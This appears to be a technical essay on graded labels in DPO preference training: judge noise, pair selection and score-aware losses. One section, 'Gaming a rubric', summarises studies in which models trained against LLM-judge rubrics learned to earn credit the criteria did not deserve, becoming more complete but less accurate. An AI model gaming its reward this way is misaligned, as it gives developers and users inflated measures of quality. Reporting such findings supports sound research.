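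Suppose that all eight continuations reach 24 after B's first line, 12 − 2 = 10, and that none do after its faulty division. The average over the two steps is 0.5. After C's first line, 12 + 2 = 14, probably none reach 24, which gives an average of 0. These scores match a careful marker's judgment, and nobody has to define a minor error to produce them. The averaging is essential because the success rate after the last step is close to zero for both solutions.

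The grade depends on the model that writes the continuations and on the difficulty of the problem. A model that rereads its work might notice that the leak should be subtracted and correct the error, which would raise C's grade without any change to C. On a hard problem, even a perfect first step might lead to the right answer only one time in ten, so a near miss there would score far below B. Sampling noise is also considerable. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/8) = 0.18. Reducing it to 0.087, the spread of scores from CU-DPO's judge on re-scoring, would take about 33 continuations for each step.

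For code, the natural grade is the share of tests that a program passes. Suppose the tank problem asks for a function that works for any pump, leak and volume. One program subtracts the leak but rounds its answer down to a whole number, a local slip like B's. Another adds the leak, as C does. If six of eight tests have whole-number answers and the other two have no leak, the first program scores 0.75 and the second 0.25. If six tests had no leak and the other two had whole-number answers, the scores would be reversed. The share of tests passed therefore measures how often an error shows up in the chosen tests, which may have little to do with how serious it is. An otherwise correct program that prints "24 minutes" where the tests expect "24" fails them all. The scale can also be coarse. HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, averages 7.7 tests per problem, so each test changes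 the score by about 0.13.

### How often noise reverses a pair

Only the judge's scores have a measured error. Mohsin and colleagues had the judge score 200 solutions five times each and found a standard deviation of 0.087, slightly below the 0.1 assumed earlier when ordering B and C. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.087 = 0.123. If the errors are also normally distributed, the chance that the worse solution gets the higher score is Φ(−gap/0.123), where gap is the difference between the two scores without error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

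| True gap | Reversed, one score each (%) | Reversed, average of five scores each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.7 | under 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 11 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 34 | 18 |

The gap between B and C is 0.3, so noise would almost never reverse their order. With a gap of 0.05, the label is not much better than a guess, and reducing the error rate to 5% would take about 17 scores for each solution.

The developer sees the recorded gap, which includes the noise. If true gaps of all sizes were equally common, a recorded gap of 0.05 would favor the worse solution 34% of the time. If most solutions to a problem are about equally good, this would happen more often.

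This affects a noticeable part of CU-DPO's training data. The second of its two training phases has 2,680 pairs. The paper reports the share of these pairs with gaps below 0.15 as 25% in its main text and 42.9% in its dataset statistics. If those gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.15, and the recorded gaps are taken as true, noise would reverse 28% of them. That is about 190 pairs if the 25% figure is right, or 325 if the 42.9% figure is right.

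Choosing the best of several solutions adds another distortion, because noise is likely to have raised the top score. If eight solutions were equally good, noise of 0.087 would still put the highest score about 0.14 above the average of the other seven. On the proof problems, the average gap between CU-DPO's best solution and the rest was only 0.119. The noise on those problems must be somewhat smaller than 0.087, since real differences in quality could only have widened the gap, but a gap of 0.119 is still weak evidence that the chosen proof is better. On the two computational sets, the average gaps were 0.204 and 0.320, which noise alone would not explain.

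Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time. If the judge always accepts C's addition as a valid method, its five scores will agree, but their average will be wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked for such errors by comparing four LLM judges with expert markers on high-school exam problems. Of 224 solutions written by language models, Gemini 3 Pro misjudged 12.8% by two marks or more, and DeepSeek-V3.2 misjudged 43.4%. The judges did worse on real students' work, where Gemini misjudged 28.7%. On a sample of 50 student answers, two human markers never differed by two marks or more.

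Mao and colleagues then examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini differed most from the experts. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about the severity of an error. Often the student had made a calculation error and Gemini gave credit for later reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The first kind of grading mistake would raise B's score and the second would raise C's, so the effect on the gap between B and C is hard to predict. Both mistakes would bring the scores they raise closer to A's.

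### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Instead of scoring B and C separately, a judge could read them side by side and say which is better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether style sways judges more when they compare answers or when they score them separately. They had a model rewrite the less-preferred of two chatbot answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. The rewrites reversed about 35% of side-by-side preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores from 1 to 7.

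Stability alone does not show that scoring is better, because a judge that gives most answers the same score would also be stable. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used formatting instructions that a program could check. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scores were tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. When one answer broke an instruction but sounded more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply and scoring stayed accurate, so the scores did reflect real differences in this task. The judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and neither experiment tested the correctness of mathematical reasoning.

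Other work favours comparing two answers over scoring each separately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that pairwise judgments agree better with human judgments, because each answer gives the judge a reference point for the other. The drawbacks of pairwise judging include favouring an answer because of its position, which developers usually counter by running both orders. Separate scores are more vulnerable to answers written to fool the judge.

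A recent result may partly reconcile these findings. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested the two methods against human scores for academic papers. Comparison had an advantage because of where the separate scores fell on the scale, and this advantage disappeared after recalibration. The judge could order the papers about as well by scoring them one at a time. If the same holds for mathematics, a developer who needs only the order of two solutions loses little by scoring them separately. Relying on the size of the gap is riskier, because a judge that gives most of its scores within a narrow band will understate every gap.

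### Gaming a rubric

A score that works well on existing solutions can fail once a model trains on it. Many rubrics consist of separate criteria, and the score is the weighted share that a solution meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can then make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a rubric for the tank problem has five equally weighted criteria: subtract the leak, divide the volume by the rate, calculate correctly, give the units and set out the work clearly. If both solutions give units, B fails only the third criterion and C fails only the first, so each scores 0.8. A larger weight on the first criterion would separate them. So would an alternative that the paper discusses, which is to group criteria and give credit only when a solution meets every criterion in the group.

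In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors grow during training. They trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models check the judge's verdicts. Before training, the judge wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria. Of the criteria that the model newly learned to satisfy during training, according to the judge, all three stronger models rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In the most common failure, about a third of cases, a criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one.

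A better judge solved only part of the problem. Judges using the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content. *MetaRubric* (2026) tracks a related fault, which it calls vacuous credit, by having a stronger model check whether the answer contains evidence for the credit it received.

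All of these experiments used reinforcement learning. The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of solutions, so the model can't adapt to the judge in the same way. It can still learn the judge's errors, because solutions that the judge overrates are more likely to be labeled as chosen. Iterative DPO samples new solutions from the trained model, and if the same judge scores them, the errors can build up over the rounds. A correlation of 0.85 before training is therefore weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on later solutions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a check that a developer could adapt to DPO. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade answers to new questions, and a widening gap between their scores is a warning sign.

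### The objection to partial credit

Some people would object to giving B any credit. If a nurse needs a drug dose, a wrong number is dangerous whether it came from a division slip or a mistaken formula. The quality of the method also doesn't reliably indicate how harmful the error is. B's answer is 8% too high and C's is 29% too low, but a misplaced decimal point, a local slip like B's, would make the answer ten times too large. A developer who wants to measure harm needs a different kind of grade, such as the payments that Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to name.

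The usual reply is that the score is for training the model, not for deciding whether anyone should accept the answer. Preferring B to C teaches the model to subtract the leak. Preferring A to B still teaches it to divide correctly, and a test of the finished model still counts 26 as wrong. A teacher who gives half marks for a sound method isn't recommending the answer either. This reply is convincing as long as developers use the score only for training, but it doesn't show that adding the preference for B over C improves accuracy.

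CU-DPO does not fully separate right and wrong answers. It sends solutions that score below 0.4 back to the model for correction, and an appendix describes 0.4 as acceptable quality. With a score of 0.5, B would pass this test despite its wrong answer. A developer with an answer key can check the answer first and use the judge only to rank solutions within each group, for example with scores from 0.6 to 1 for right answers and from 0 to 0.5 for wrong ones. No wrong answer could then outscore a right one. The drawback is that a solution that reaches 24 by luck would score above B, and as Shao and colleagues note, models sometimes reach correct answers through flawed logic.

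## Choosing which solutions to pair

A developer who has scored the solutions can use the scores to choose which pairs to train on. This doesn't change the DPO loss, which still compares only a chosen solution with a rejected one.

### How CU-DPO builds its pairs

Mohsin and colleagues start with 450 problems, 150 each from DeepMath, HARDMath2 and ProofNet. The base model answers each problem eight times, using a different prompt each time. The prompts ask for different approaches, such as working step by step, reasoning backwards from the goal, or solving numerically. The judge then scores all 3,600 solutions.

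For the first training phase, they pair the highest-scoring solution to each problem with each of the other seven, which gives 3,150 pairs. They leave out the other 21 possible pairs per problem because those only rank the weaker approaches. They argue that such pairs also give conflicting signals, but preferring A to B and B to C is consistent and places B in the middle. Still, the order of the weaker approaches matters little if the aim is only to teach the model which approach is best.

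For the tank problem, this rule produces the same two pairs as an answer key. The scores matter only when several solutions are right or none are. If the model had written only B and C, an answer key would give no pair, while this rule would give B over C. The rule must prefer wrong solutions fairly often, since the solution the judge scored highest was wrong for about three in ten problems on one of the computational collections.

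In the next step, self-repair, the base model tries to fix the 1,247 of 3,600 solutions that scored below 0.4. It is told that each solution contains errors and keeps the same approach while correcting them, without seeing the score or the right answer. The model has up to five attempts per solution, and Mohsin and colleagues keep the result only if the judge scores it higher than the original. They report that 1,095 of the 1,247 solutions (87.8%) reached 0.6 or more, after 2.3 rounds on average.

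That success rate is probably too high. The same model solves only 64%, 42% and 39% of held-out problems from the three collections, so it would be surprising if it could truly fix seven in eight of its worst solutions without help. The judge that found the original faulty also decides whether the repair worked, and keeping only the repairs with improved scores favours those that scored well by luck. The threshold is also odd, because it excludes B from repair even though B needs only one division redone. C is sent back for repair, but a model that keeps its approach, as instructed, might go on adding the leak.

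The second phase uses 2,680 pairs, about six per problem. Mohsin and colleagues sort the candidate pairs by score gap into three groups (0.30 or more, 0.15 to 0.30, and below 0.15) and sample from each, so that small gaps are well represented. They say that both solutions in a pair were written under the same prompt, and that the preferred one is typically a repair of the other. But their dataset statistics show 1,989 pairs in which both solutions are originals. Each prompt produced only one original per problem, so these pairs must compare solutions from different prompts. If each solution to the tank problem came from a different prompt, the second phase could include a repaired C over the original C in either case, but it could include B over C only if the statistics are right.

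### Pairs in which both solutions are wrong

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested pairs like B over C by training on nothing else. They needed tasks with an independent measure of how wrong an answer is, and chose four:

- a knowledge puzzle with three blanks, measured by the share filled correctly
- the shortest path through a network, measured by how much too long the answer is
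- a short biography, measured by the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports
- multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, measured by another model's plausibility score

Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each generated ten answers per question. Yao and colleagues removed the correct answers and had LLM judges rank the wrong ones.

The judges often misordered wrong answers. When GPT-4o compared two wrong answers directly, it agreed with the measure 56% of the time, or 62% after Yao and colleagues dropped verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. Its agreement was highest, at 71%, when it scored each answer from 0 to 5 and they kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps. It was noticeably worse at ordering its own answers than those of the other two models.

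They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs at a time. The table shows the average accuracy gain across the four tasks, in percentage points.

| How the pairs were ordered and selected | Llama's own answers | Answers from all three models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores, largest 10% of gaps | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o scores, largest 50% of gaps | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o comparing two answers | 4.1 | 3.7 |
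| The independent measure, any gap | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Accuracy rose even though no training pair contained a right answer. With the best set of pairs, it rose from 14.2% to 30.3% on shortest paths and from 2.7% to 12.9% on biographies, but by one percentage point or less on the other two tasks. Each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Accuracy hardly changed on two related tasks that were not used in training.

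When right answers were available, pairing them with wrong answers usually worked better than pairing two wrong answers. On the knowledge puzzle, right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy to 80.5%, while wrong-over-wrong pairs reached at most 62.7%. The exception was the shortest-path task, where right-over-wrong pairs reached 26.8%, wrong-over-wrong pairs 30.3%, and an equal mix 30.8%.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, ran a similar comparison on mathematics. They drew right and wrong solutions to 3,500 problems from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and trained the 8-billion-parameter version on each of the four combinations of preferred and rejected solutions. The base model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks. Right-over-wrong pairs raised this to 73.0%, while wrong-over-wrong pairs raised it to 71.9%, the smallest gain of the four. Even wrong-over-right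 pairs helped more than wrong-over-wrong pairs. If reversed labels help, part of the gain must come from something other than learning which answer is right, so the 0.8-point gain from wrong-over-wrong pairs is poor evidence that the order within them mattered. However, Lee and colleagues defined the four sets by final answers, and pairs carefully ordered like B over C might do better.

Pairs of wrong answers are hard to avoid on difficult tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) pairs answers from a larger and a smaller model. Checking answers against the key could order only 17.6% to 23.6% of its pairs, and in most of the rest both answers were wrong. A developer with such data has to rank wrong answers or discard most of the pairs. When correct solutions are plentiful, the evidence favours using them, with B over C as a supplement.

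### Large gaps or small ones

The usual argument for choosing pairs with large gaps is that their labels are more reliable, because judge noise reverses many pairs with small gaps. The table from Yao and colleagues supports this choice: moving from the largest half of gaps to the largest tenth roughly doubled the gain in accuracy. A large difference between two answers may also be useful in itself, since pairs ordered by the independent measure had no labelling errors by that measure, yet did worse than GPT-4o's most widely separated pairs.

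Lee and colleagues found that a few thousand such pairs can be enough. They had a judge rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy, arithmetic and whether each step follows from the one before. For each quality, they then trained on the pairs whose ratings differed most. The 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps matched or beat the full set of 16,500, and 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points on hard mathematics. Selecting by how well the steps followed one another worked most consistently. That criterion would be a poor guide to C, whose second step follows from its first. Matching the full set does not prove that large gaps were the reason, because 5,000 pairs drawn at random might also come close.

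The argument for small gaps is that they teach finer distinctions. A model can quickly learn to separate a good solution from a very poor one, after which the pair contributes little. Mohsin and colleagues include gaps below 0.15 in their second phase for this reason. They report higher accuracy after that phase, but the phase also introduces repaired solutions, so the gain can't be attributed to small gaps alone.

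Yao and colleagues provide some evidence that training on pairs with large gaps can worsen calibration. On the knowledge puzzle, they measured calibration error, the average difference between how confident the model is and how often it is right. When they trained on pairs of Llama's own answers, keeping only the tenth with the largest gaps, this error rose from 0.235 to 0.315. Training on direct comparisons, which did not exclude close pairs, cut it to 0.096. They suspect that a model trained only on easy distinctions learns less about when it might be wrong.

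Part of the dispute comes from using "gap" or "margin" for both the score gap (or its equivalent from an outside reward model) and the trained model's own reward gap h. *Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the two. Pairs with a large h had outside gaps of every size, including strongly negative ones. One outside reward model can also give a pair a large gap while another gives it a small one, even when the two models do about equally well on a standard test. To address this, the paper converts several kinds of gap to probabilities and combines them.

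Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two quantities differently, favouring pairs with a large outside gap that the model's own gap has not yet matched. Suppose one unit of score counts as five units of reward, so that the target reward gap is 2.0 for A over B and 3.5 for A over C. If the model's gaps are already 0.5 and 3.3, it is 1.5 short of the target on the first pair and 0.2 short on the second. The method therefore favours A over B, although its score gap is smaller. Huang and colleagues report better results than with either kind of gap alone, across several base models and training objectives. The calculation depends on the conversion rate between score and reward, which someone has to choose.

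"Difficult" is just as ambiguous. A pair can be difficult because its two answers are close in quality, because the problem is hard for the model, or because both answers are far beyond what the model can write. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, emphasize hard problems. They sample 16 solutions to each problem, give more weight to problems that the model often gets wrong, and reject the most common wrong answer, so a repeated mistake counts for more than an occasional one. Across three models and four preference losses, the extra weight improved accuracy on 500 MATH problems in eight of twelve comparisons. The average gain was 0.6 points, or three problems, which is too small to be strong evidence that the weighting helps.

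Pairs in which both answers are much better than the model's own carry a clearer risk. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over answers from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Both pairings left the model performing worse than before training. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both dropped during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

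### Binary labels on well-chosen pairs

The same paper makes the best case that a developer doesn't need graded labels. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it can already write. To build a pair, they take one answer from a small model and one from an even smaller model in the same family, then mark the larger model's answer as chosen, without using a judge or an answer key.

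They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, and compared the results with those from training on the original Tülu 3 preference data. Those data contain answers from much stronger models, which GPT-4o scored for about $10,000.

| Preference data | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
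| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets did as well as the expensive one. Relabelling its pairs with GPT-4o changed about a fifth of the labels and lowered the average slightly, to 62.9. So in this experiment, GPT-4o's labels worked no better than rough guesses based on model size.

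In a toy experiment by Geng and colleagues, DPO pushed a model far beyond its training examples. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers instead reduced the number to about four. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired answers, and the binary labels contained no information about how far to move it. This is helpful when the preferred answers are more accurate, but harmful when they just have more headings.

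Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose parameters form a vector. Training on a pair of teachers moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors. If the chosen teacher is more accurate, that difference points partly towards the ideal parameters, even if both teachers are poor. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which do harm if they align with the student's. With many parameters, random errors rarely align, so most pairs of teachers help. When the teachers and student are language models, the errors they share may well be less random.

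The size of the quality difference between paired answers matters even when the labels are binary. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average rating gap until about 0.55 (about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1), then levelled off. This figure is an average over a whole dataset, including pairs whose preferred answer was rated lower, so it is not a cut-off for single pairs. The developers here use graded information only once, to pick the two models.

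In *Olmo 3*, Team Olmo used this method because further supervised fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3 32B made the model worse. To learn from those solutions another way, they paired them with the worst solutions they could get. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on the resulting data at first lowered the accuracy of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The same recipe had not done this to a conventional model, and the developers solved the problem by switching off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the subnetworks. Lee and colleagues found that the method also works for mathematical reasoning, where unchecked pairs from models of 7 and 3 billion parameters helped about as much as DeepSeek-R1 solutions sorted into right and wrong.

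The most serious challenge comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), which took a preference dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a judge, and regenerated the answers with one larger and one smaller model. The original data improved a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model by 4.8 points on average, while the single-pair versions lowered its score by 0.1. Results were similar for six other models. Geng and colleagues had matched judged data when training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. It isn't clear why the results differ so much, though the generators and the size of the trained model both changed.

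Curci and colleagues blame style. If the chosen model uses some formatting habit in a share p₁ of its answers and the rejected model in a share p₂, a rule that looks only at this habit picks the chosen answer with probability

½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|.

If one model boxes its final answer 90% of the time and the other 30%, picking the boxed solution, and guessing when both or neither are boxed, identifies the first model's solution in 80% of pairs. More data from the same two models will not help, because it will contain the same formatting difference. In one dataset, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time. In another, a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected solutions to GSM8K problems almost perfectly from formatting alone. Using solutions from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average score for three of four trained models, but they remained well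 behind models trained on judged data.

Sampling solutions from one model under one prompt avoids most of this problem. Repaired solutions still have it, because CU-DPO keeps a repair only if it beats its original. For example, if the repair prompt makes the model write "corrected" in the first line, that word predicts the label.

### Rejected solutions from smaller models

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* that a model can learn more from a smaller model's wrong solutions than from its own. Developers often take the chosen solution from a strong teacher and the rejected one from the model they are training, on the theory that a model learns most from its own mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics, pairing correct solutions from a teacher with wrong ones and varying only the source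 of the wrong ones. On programming, all 18 combinations with a smaller source did better than using the model's own mistakes. For the 14-billion-parameter model, switching to rejected solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model added 3.1 points on programming and 1.9 on mathematics.

Their explanation is that a capable model's mistakes tend to be near misses, which share most of their content with the correct solution and are already likely under the reference model. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest is clearly different from the correct one. A near miss would be a program that works except when every number is negative, in which case it returns zero.

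In a further test, Cai and colleagues separated likelihood from quality by taking eight wrong programs per problem from the same source and selecting either the less likely or the more likely ones. They kept only problems where the two selections passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the less likely programs gave 63.1% accuracy and the more likely ones 61.9%. The share of tests passed is a kind of score, so pairs with equal scores differed in their value for training, which a score gap can't capture.

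Part of the benefit doesn't depend on the specific errors in a rejected solution, since rejected programs taken from other problems still worked better than random text, as did programs with their tokens shuffled. Cai and colleagues always used correct solutions as the preferred ones, so their work shows that B may be worse than C to pair with A, but not that distinguishing B from C is useless.

### A rule for choosing pairs

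A developer with both scores and an answer key can start by pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones, using the highest-scoring correct solution as the chosen answer. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the quality of the chosen answer often mattered more than the contrast between the two answers. The chosen answer should also be one the model could plausibly learn to write, given the results when both answers came from much stronger models.

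The rejected solution should then be clearly worse. Given the noise measured for CU-DPO's judge, two solutions scored 0.2 apart have about a 5% chance of being ranked in the wrong order, if gaps of all sizes are equally common. Averaging five scores per solution lowers the gap needed for that error rate to about 0.09. Among rejected solutions with a large enough gap, the developer can favour those with lower probability under the reference model, as long as they are real attempts at the task. For the tank problem, this favours the pair in which A is preferred and C is rejected. Rejecting B instead also meets the cut-off, but A and B differ in only a few tokens, which causes separate problems.

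Pairs of two wrong solutions are mainly for problems where none of the solutions is right, and they must meet the same minimum score gap. Preferring B over C, with a gap of 0.3, qualifies. A pair with a gap below the minimum is worth including only if the developer has re-scored the solutions and wants the model to learn that particular distinction.

Two checks take little compute compared with training. First, the developer can fit a simple classifier to predict which solution was chosen from length and formatting alone. If it does much better than chance, the developer should rebalance the pairs before training on them. Second, the developer can train on an equal number of right-over-wrong pairs drawn at random. If the selected pairs do no better, the developer has no reason to collect scores at this stage.

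## Putting the score into the training loss

Choosing pairs by score still gives the loss only the order of the two solutions. A developer can also put the score gap ΔU into the loss itself, and researchers have proposed several ways to do so. Every loss that trains on pairs depends on the model only through the reward gap h, so its gradient has the form

∇loss = (dloss/dh) · β · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)].

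The losses differ only in the first factor. The push on a pair is this factor with its sign reversed. It widens the reward gap when positive and narrows it when negative. The resting point is the value of h at which the push is zero.

| Loss | Formula | Push | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary DPO | −log σ(h) | σ(−h) | none |
| Offset | −log σ(h − ΔU) | σ(ΔU − h) | none |
| Weighted | −ΔU log σ(h) | ΔU σ(−h) | none |
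| Geometric averaging | −log σ((2p − 1)h) | (2p − 1) σ(−(2p − 1)h) | none |
| Soft label | −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h) | p − σ(h) | h = ΔU |
| Squared error | (h − ΔU)² | 2(ΔU − h) | h = ΔU |

Here the soft label p, the probability that training assigns to the chosen answer being better, is set to σ(ΔU). The table counts one unit of score as one unit of reward. A different conversion would change the numbers below considerably, but not which losses have a stationary point.

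### Offsets

ODPO, a method by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, subtracts an offset from the reward gap inside the loss. The offset is α·f(score gap), where f is an increasing function and α controls the strength. When α = 0, the loss is ordinary DPO.

The loss with an offset comes from an equivalent form of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer's reward receives independent Gumbel noise and the answer with the higher total wins. The chosen answer wins with probability σ(h), and it wins by more than the offset with probability σ(h − offset). The loss is the negative log of this second probability.

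A win by more than 0.4 keeps getting more likely as h grows, so the loss has no minimum at h = 0.4 or anywhere else. When the reward gap equals the offset, the push is still 0.5, as strong as in binary DPO at the start of training. The push is somewhat above 0.5 before that point and below 0.5 after it, with no abrupt change there, although the paper describes the loss as enforcing a gap of at least the offset.

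The reward gaps still depend on the scores under the offset loss. Suppose the gaps of A over B and A over C move independently, each at a speed equal to its push. Under binary DPO the two gaps are always equal. Under the offset loss both grow without limit, but the gap for A over C exceeds the other by an amount that approaches 0.3, the difference between the two offsets, because the offset loss is the DPO loss shifted by ΔU along the reward-gap axis. In a real language model the gaps don't move independently, so the difference would match 0.3 less exactly.

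### Weights

The simplest change is to multiply each pair's DPO loss by its score gap. A positive multiplier changes the loss's steepness but still leaves it without a minimum at any finite margin. In the same thought experiment, the lead of A over C approaches log(0.7/0.4) = 0.56. This limit depends only on the ratio of the two score gaps, so doubling every score would not change it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, use weights to train neural networks on problems such as choosing which customers to visit on a route of limited length. The value of each solution is known exactly there, so a binary label throws away information that costs nothing. Their weight is

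w = 1 + λ · (score gap) / (average score gap in the batch),

where λ sets how much the gap matters. If the two tank pairs make up the batch and λ = 1, the average gap is 0.55 and the weights are 1.73 and 2.27. The 1 in the formula keeps near ties from dropping out of training. Part of the motivation is that standard reinforcement learning already scales its updates by differences in reward, and weighting brings preference training closer to this. Zhang and colleagues note that the resemblance doesn't guarantee better results.

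The version they actually train adds a term for the opposite outcome, always with weight 1:

loss = −w log σ(h) − log σ(−h).

Their method has no reference model, so h is a multiple of the difference in log-probability between the two solutions. With the extra term, the push becomes w σ(−h) − σ(h), which is zero at h = log w, or 0.55 for A over B and 0.82 for A over C. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best gap grows with the difference in reward, as it does here. Dividing the loss by 1 + w turns it into a soft-label loss with p = w/(1 + w), which is 0.63 and 0.69 for the two pairs.

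### Soft labels

The soft-label loss, also known as conservative DPO, is the average loss from section two for pairs with split votes, with the share of votes replaced by a chosen number p. Its gradient with respect to h is zero when σ(h) = p, so setting p = σ(ΔU) puts the minimum at h = ΔU. If the reward gap h rises above ΔU, the gradient changes sign and training lowers h again.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) use this loss in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* with p = σ(γm), where m is the difference between two quality ratings and γ is a scaling factor. The loss is therefore lowest at h = γm. Kim and colleagues expect such finite targets to reduce overfitting.

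On a problem with a known answer, the developer uses a label of 0.599 only to set the resting point. The label can't be an accurate estimate of the chance that A is better than B, because that chance is 1 (see section two).

### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, put the soft label in a different place. They replace the probability of the chosen answer with a weighted geometric mean of both answers' probabilities,

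π(chosen)^p · π(rejected)^(1−p),

and swap the exponents for the rejected answer. They do this for the trained model and the reference model, and treat the normalizing constants as fixed. After taking logs, most of the terms cancel, and what remains is the DPO loss with h multiplied by 2p − 1. This factor is 1 for a certain label and 0 for a tie.

At the start of training, geometric averaging pushes on the reward gap with strength p − 0.5, the same as the soft-label loss. The two then diverge, because geometric averaging has no gap size at which it stops and keeps widening the gap for every pair with p above 0.5. For ties, where p = 0.5, the soft-label loss pulls the reward gap back to zero if it has drifted, while geometric averaging applies no push. Furuta and colleagues prefer geometric averaging's treatment of ties, arguing that two equally good answers give no reason to change the model.

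Since h is proportional to β, multiplying it by 2p − 1 is equivalent to giving each pair its own, smaller β. For the tank problem the factors are 0.197 and 0.336, so a β of 0.1 becomes about 0.020 for A over B and 0.034 for A over C. With a smaller β, the push fades more slowly as the gap grows, so once both reward gaps exceed about 4.9, the push is stronger on A over B than on A over C. If the gaps again move independently, the gap for A over B overtakes the gap for A over C when both reach about 7.6. The pair with the smaller difference in quality would then have the larger reward gap, the reverse of what a developer would want. At β = 0.1, a gap of 7.6 means a shift of 76 in log-probability, which a short run may never reach.

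### Squared error

A developer who wants h to equal ΔU can penalize the squared difference between them during training. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) does this with any reward that can score single answers. It starts from the same closed-form solution as DPO. DPO then puts the implied reward gap into the Bradley–Terry model, whereas REBEL fits that gap to the known difference in reward.

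If the fit is perfect, the trained model is section one's ideal model with the score U as the reward:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(U(x, y)/β).

The soft-label loss has the same solution when p = σ(ΔU). In section one's example, the reference log-probabilities were −40 for A and −38 for B, so the reference model was 7.4 times as likely to write B as A. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.4 shifts the log-probability difference by 4 in A's favour, so the trained model is 7.4 times as likely to write A as B.

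Gao and colleagues designed the method for repeated rounds, in which the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next round and generates at least one answer in each pair. The resting point applies to each round separately. If three rounds each reached it exactly, the gaps measured against the original model would be 1.2 and 2.1.

The cardinal DPO loss from Whitfill and Slocum is the same squared error, with ΔU replaced by the amount an annotator would pay for the better answer. They acknowledge the match with REBEL but think the labels should come from people, not from a reward model trained on binary comparisons.

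Identity preference optimization also uses a squared error, but with a fixed target, which is h = 0.5 for every pair in the units used here. Fixed targets conflict when pairs share solutions. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, then A leads C by 1, not the target of 0.5. The best compromise is a gap of 0.33 between A and B, 0.33 between B and C, and 0.67 between A and C. Score gaps never conflict in this way because they add up. If A scores 0.4 above B and B scores 0.3 above C, then A scores 0.7 above C.

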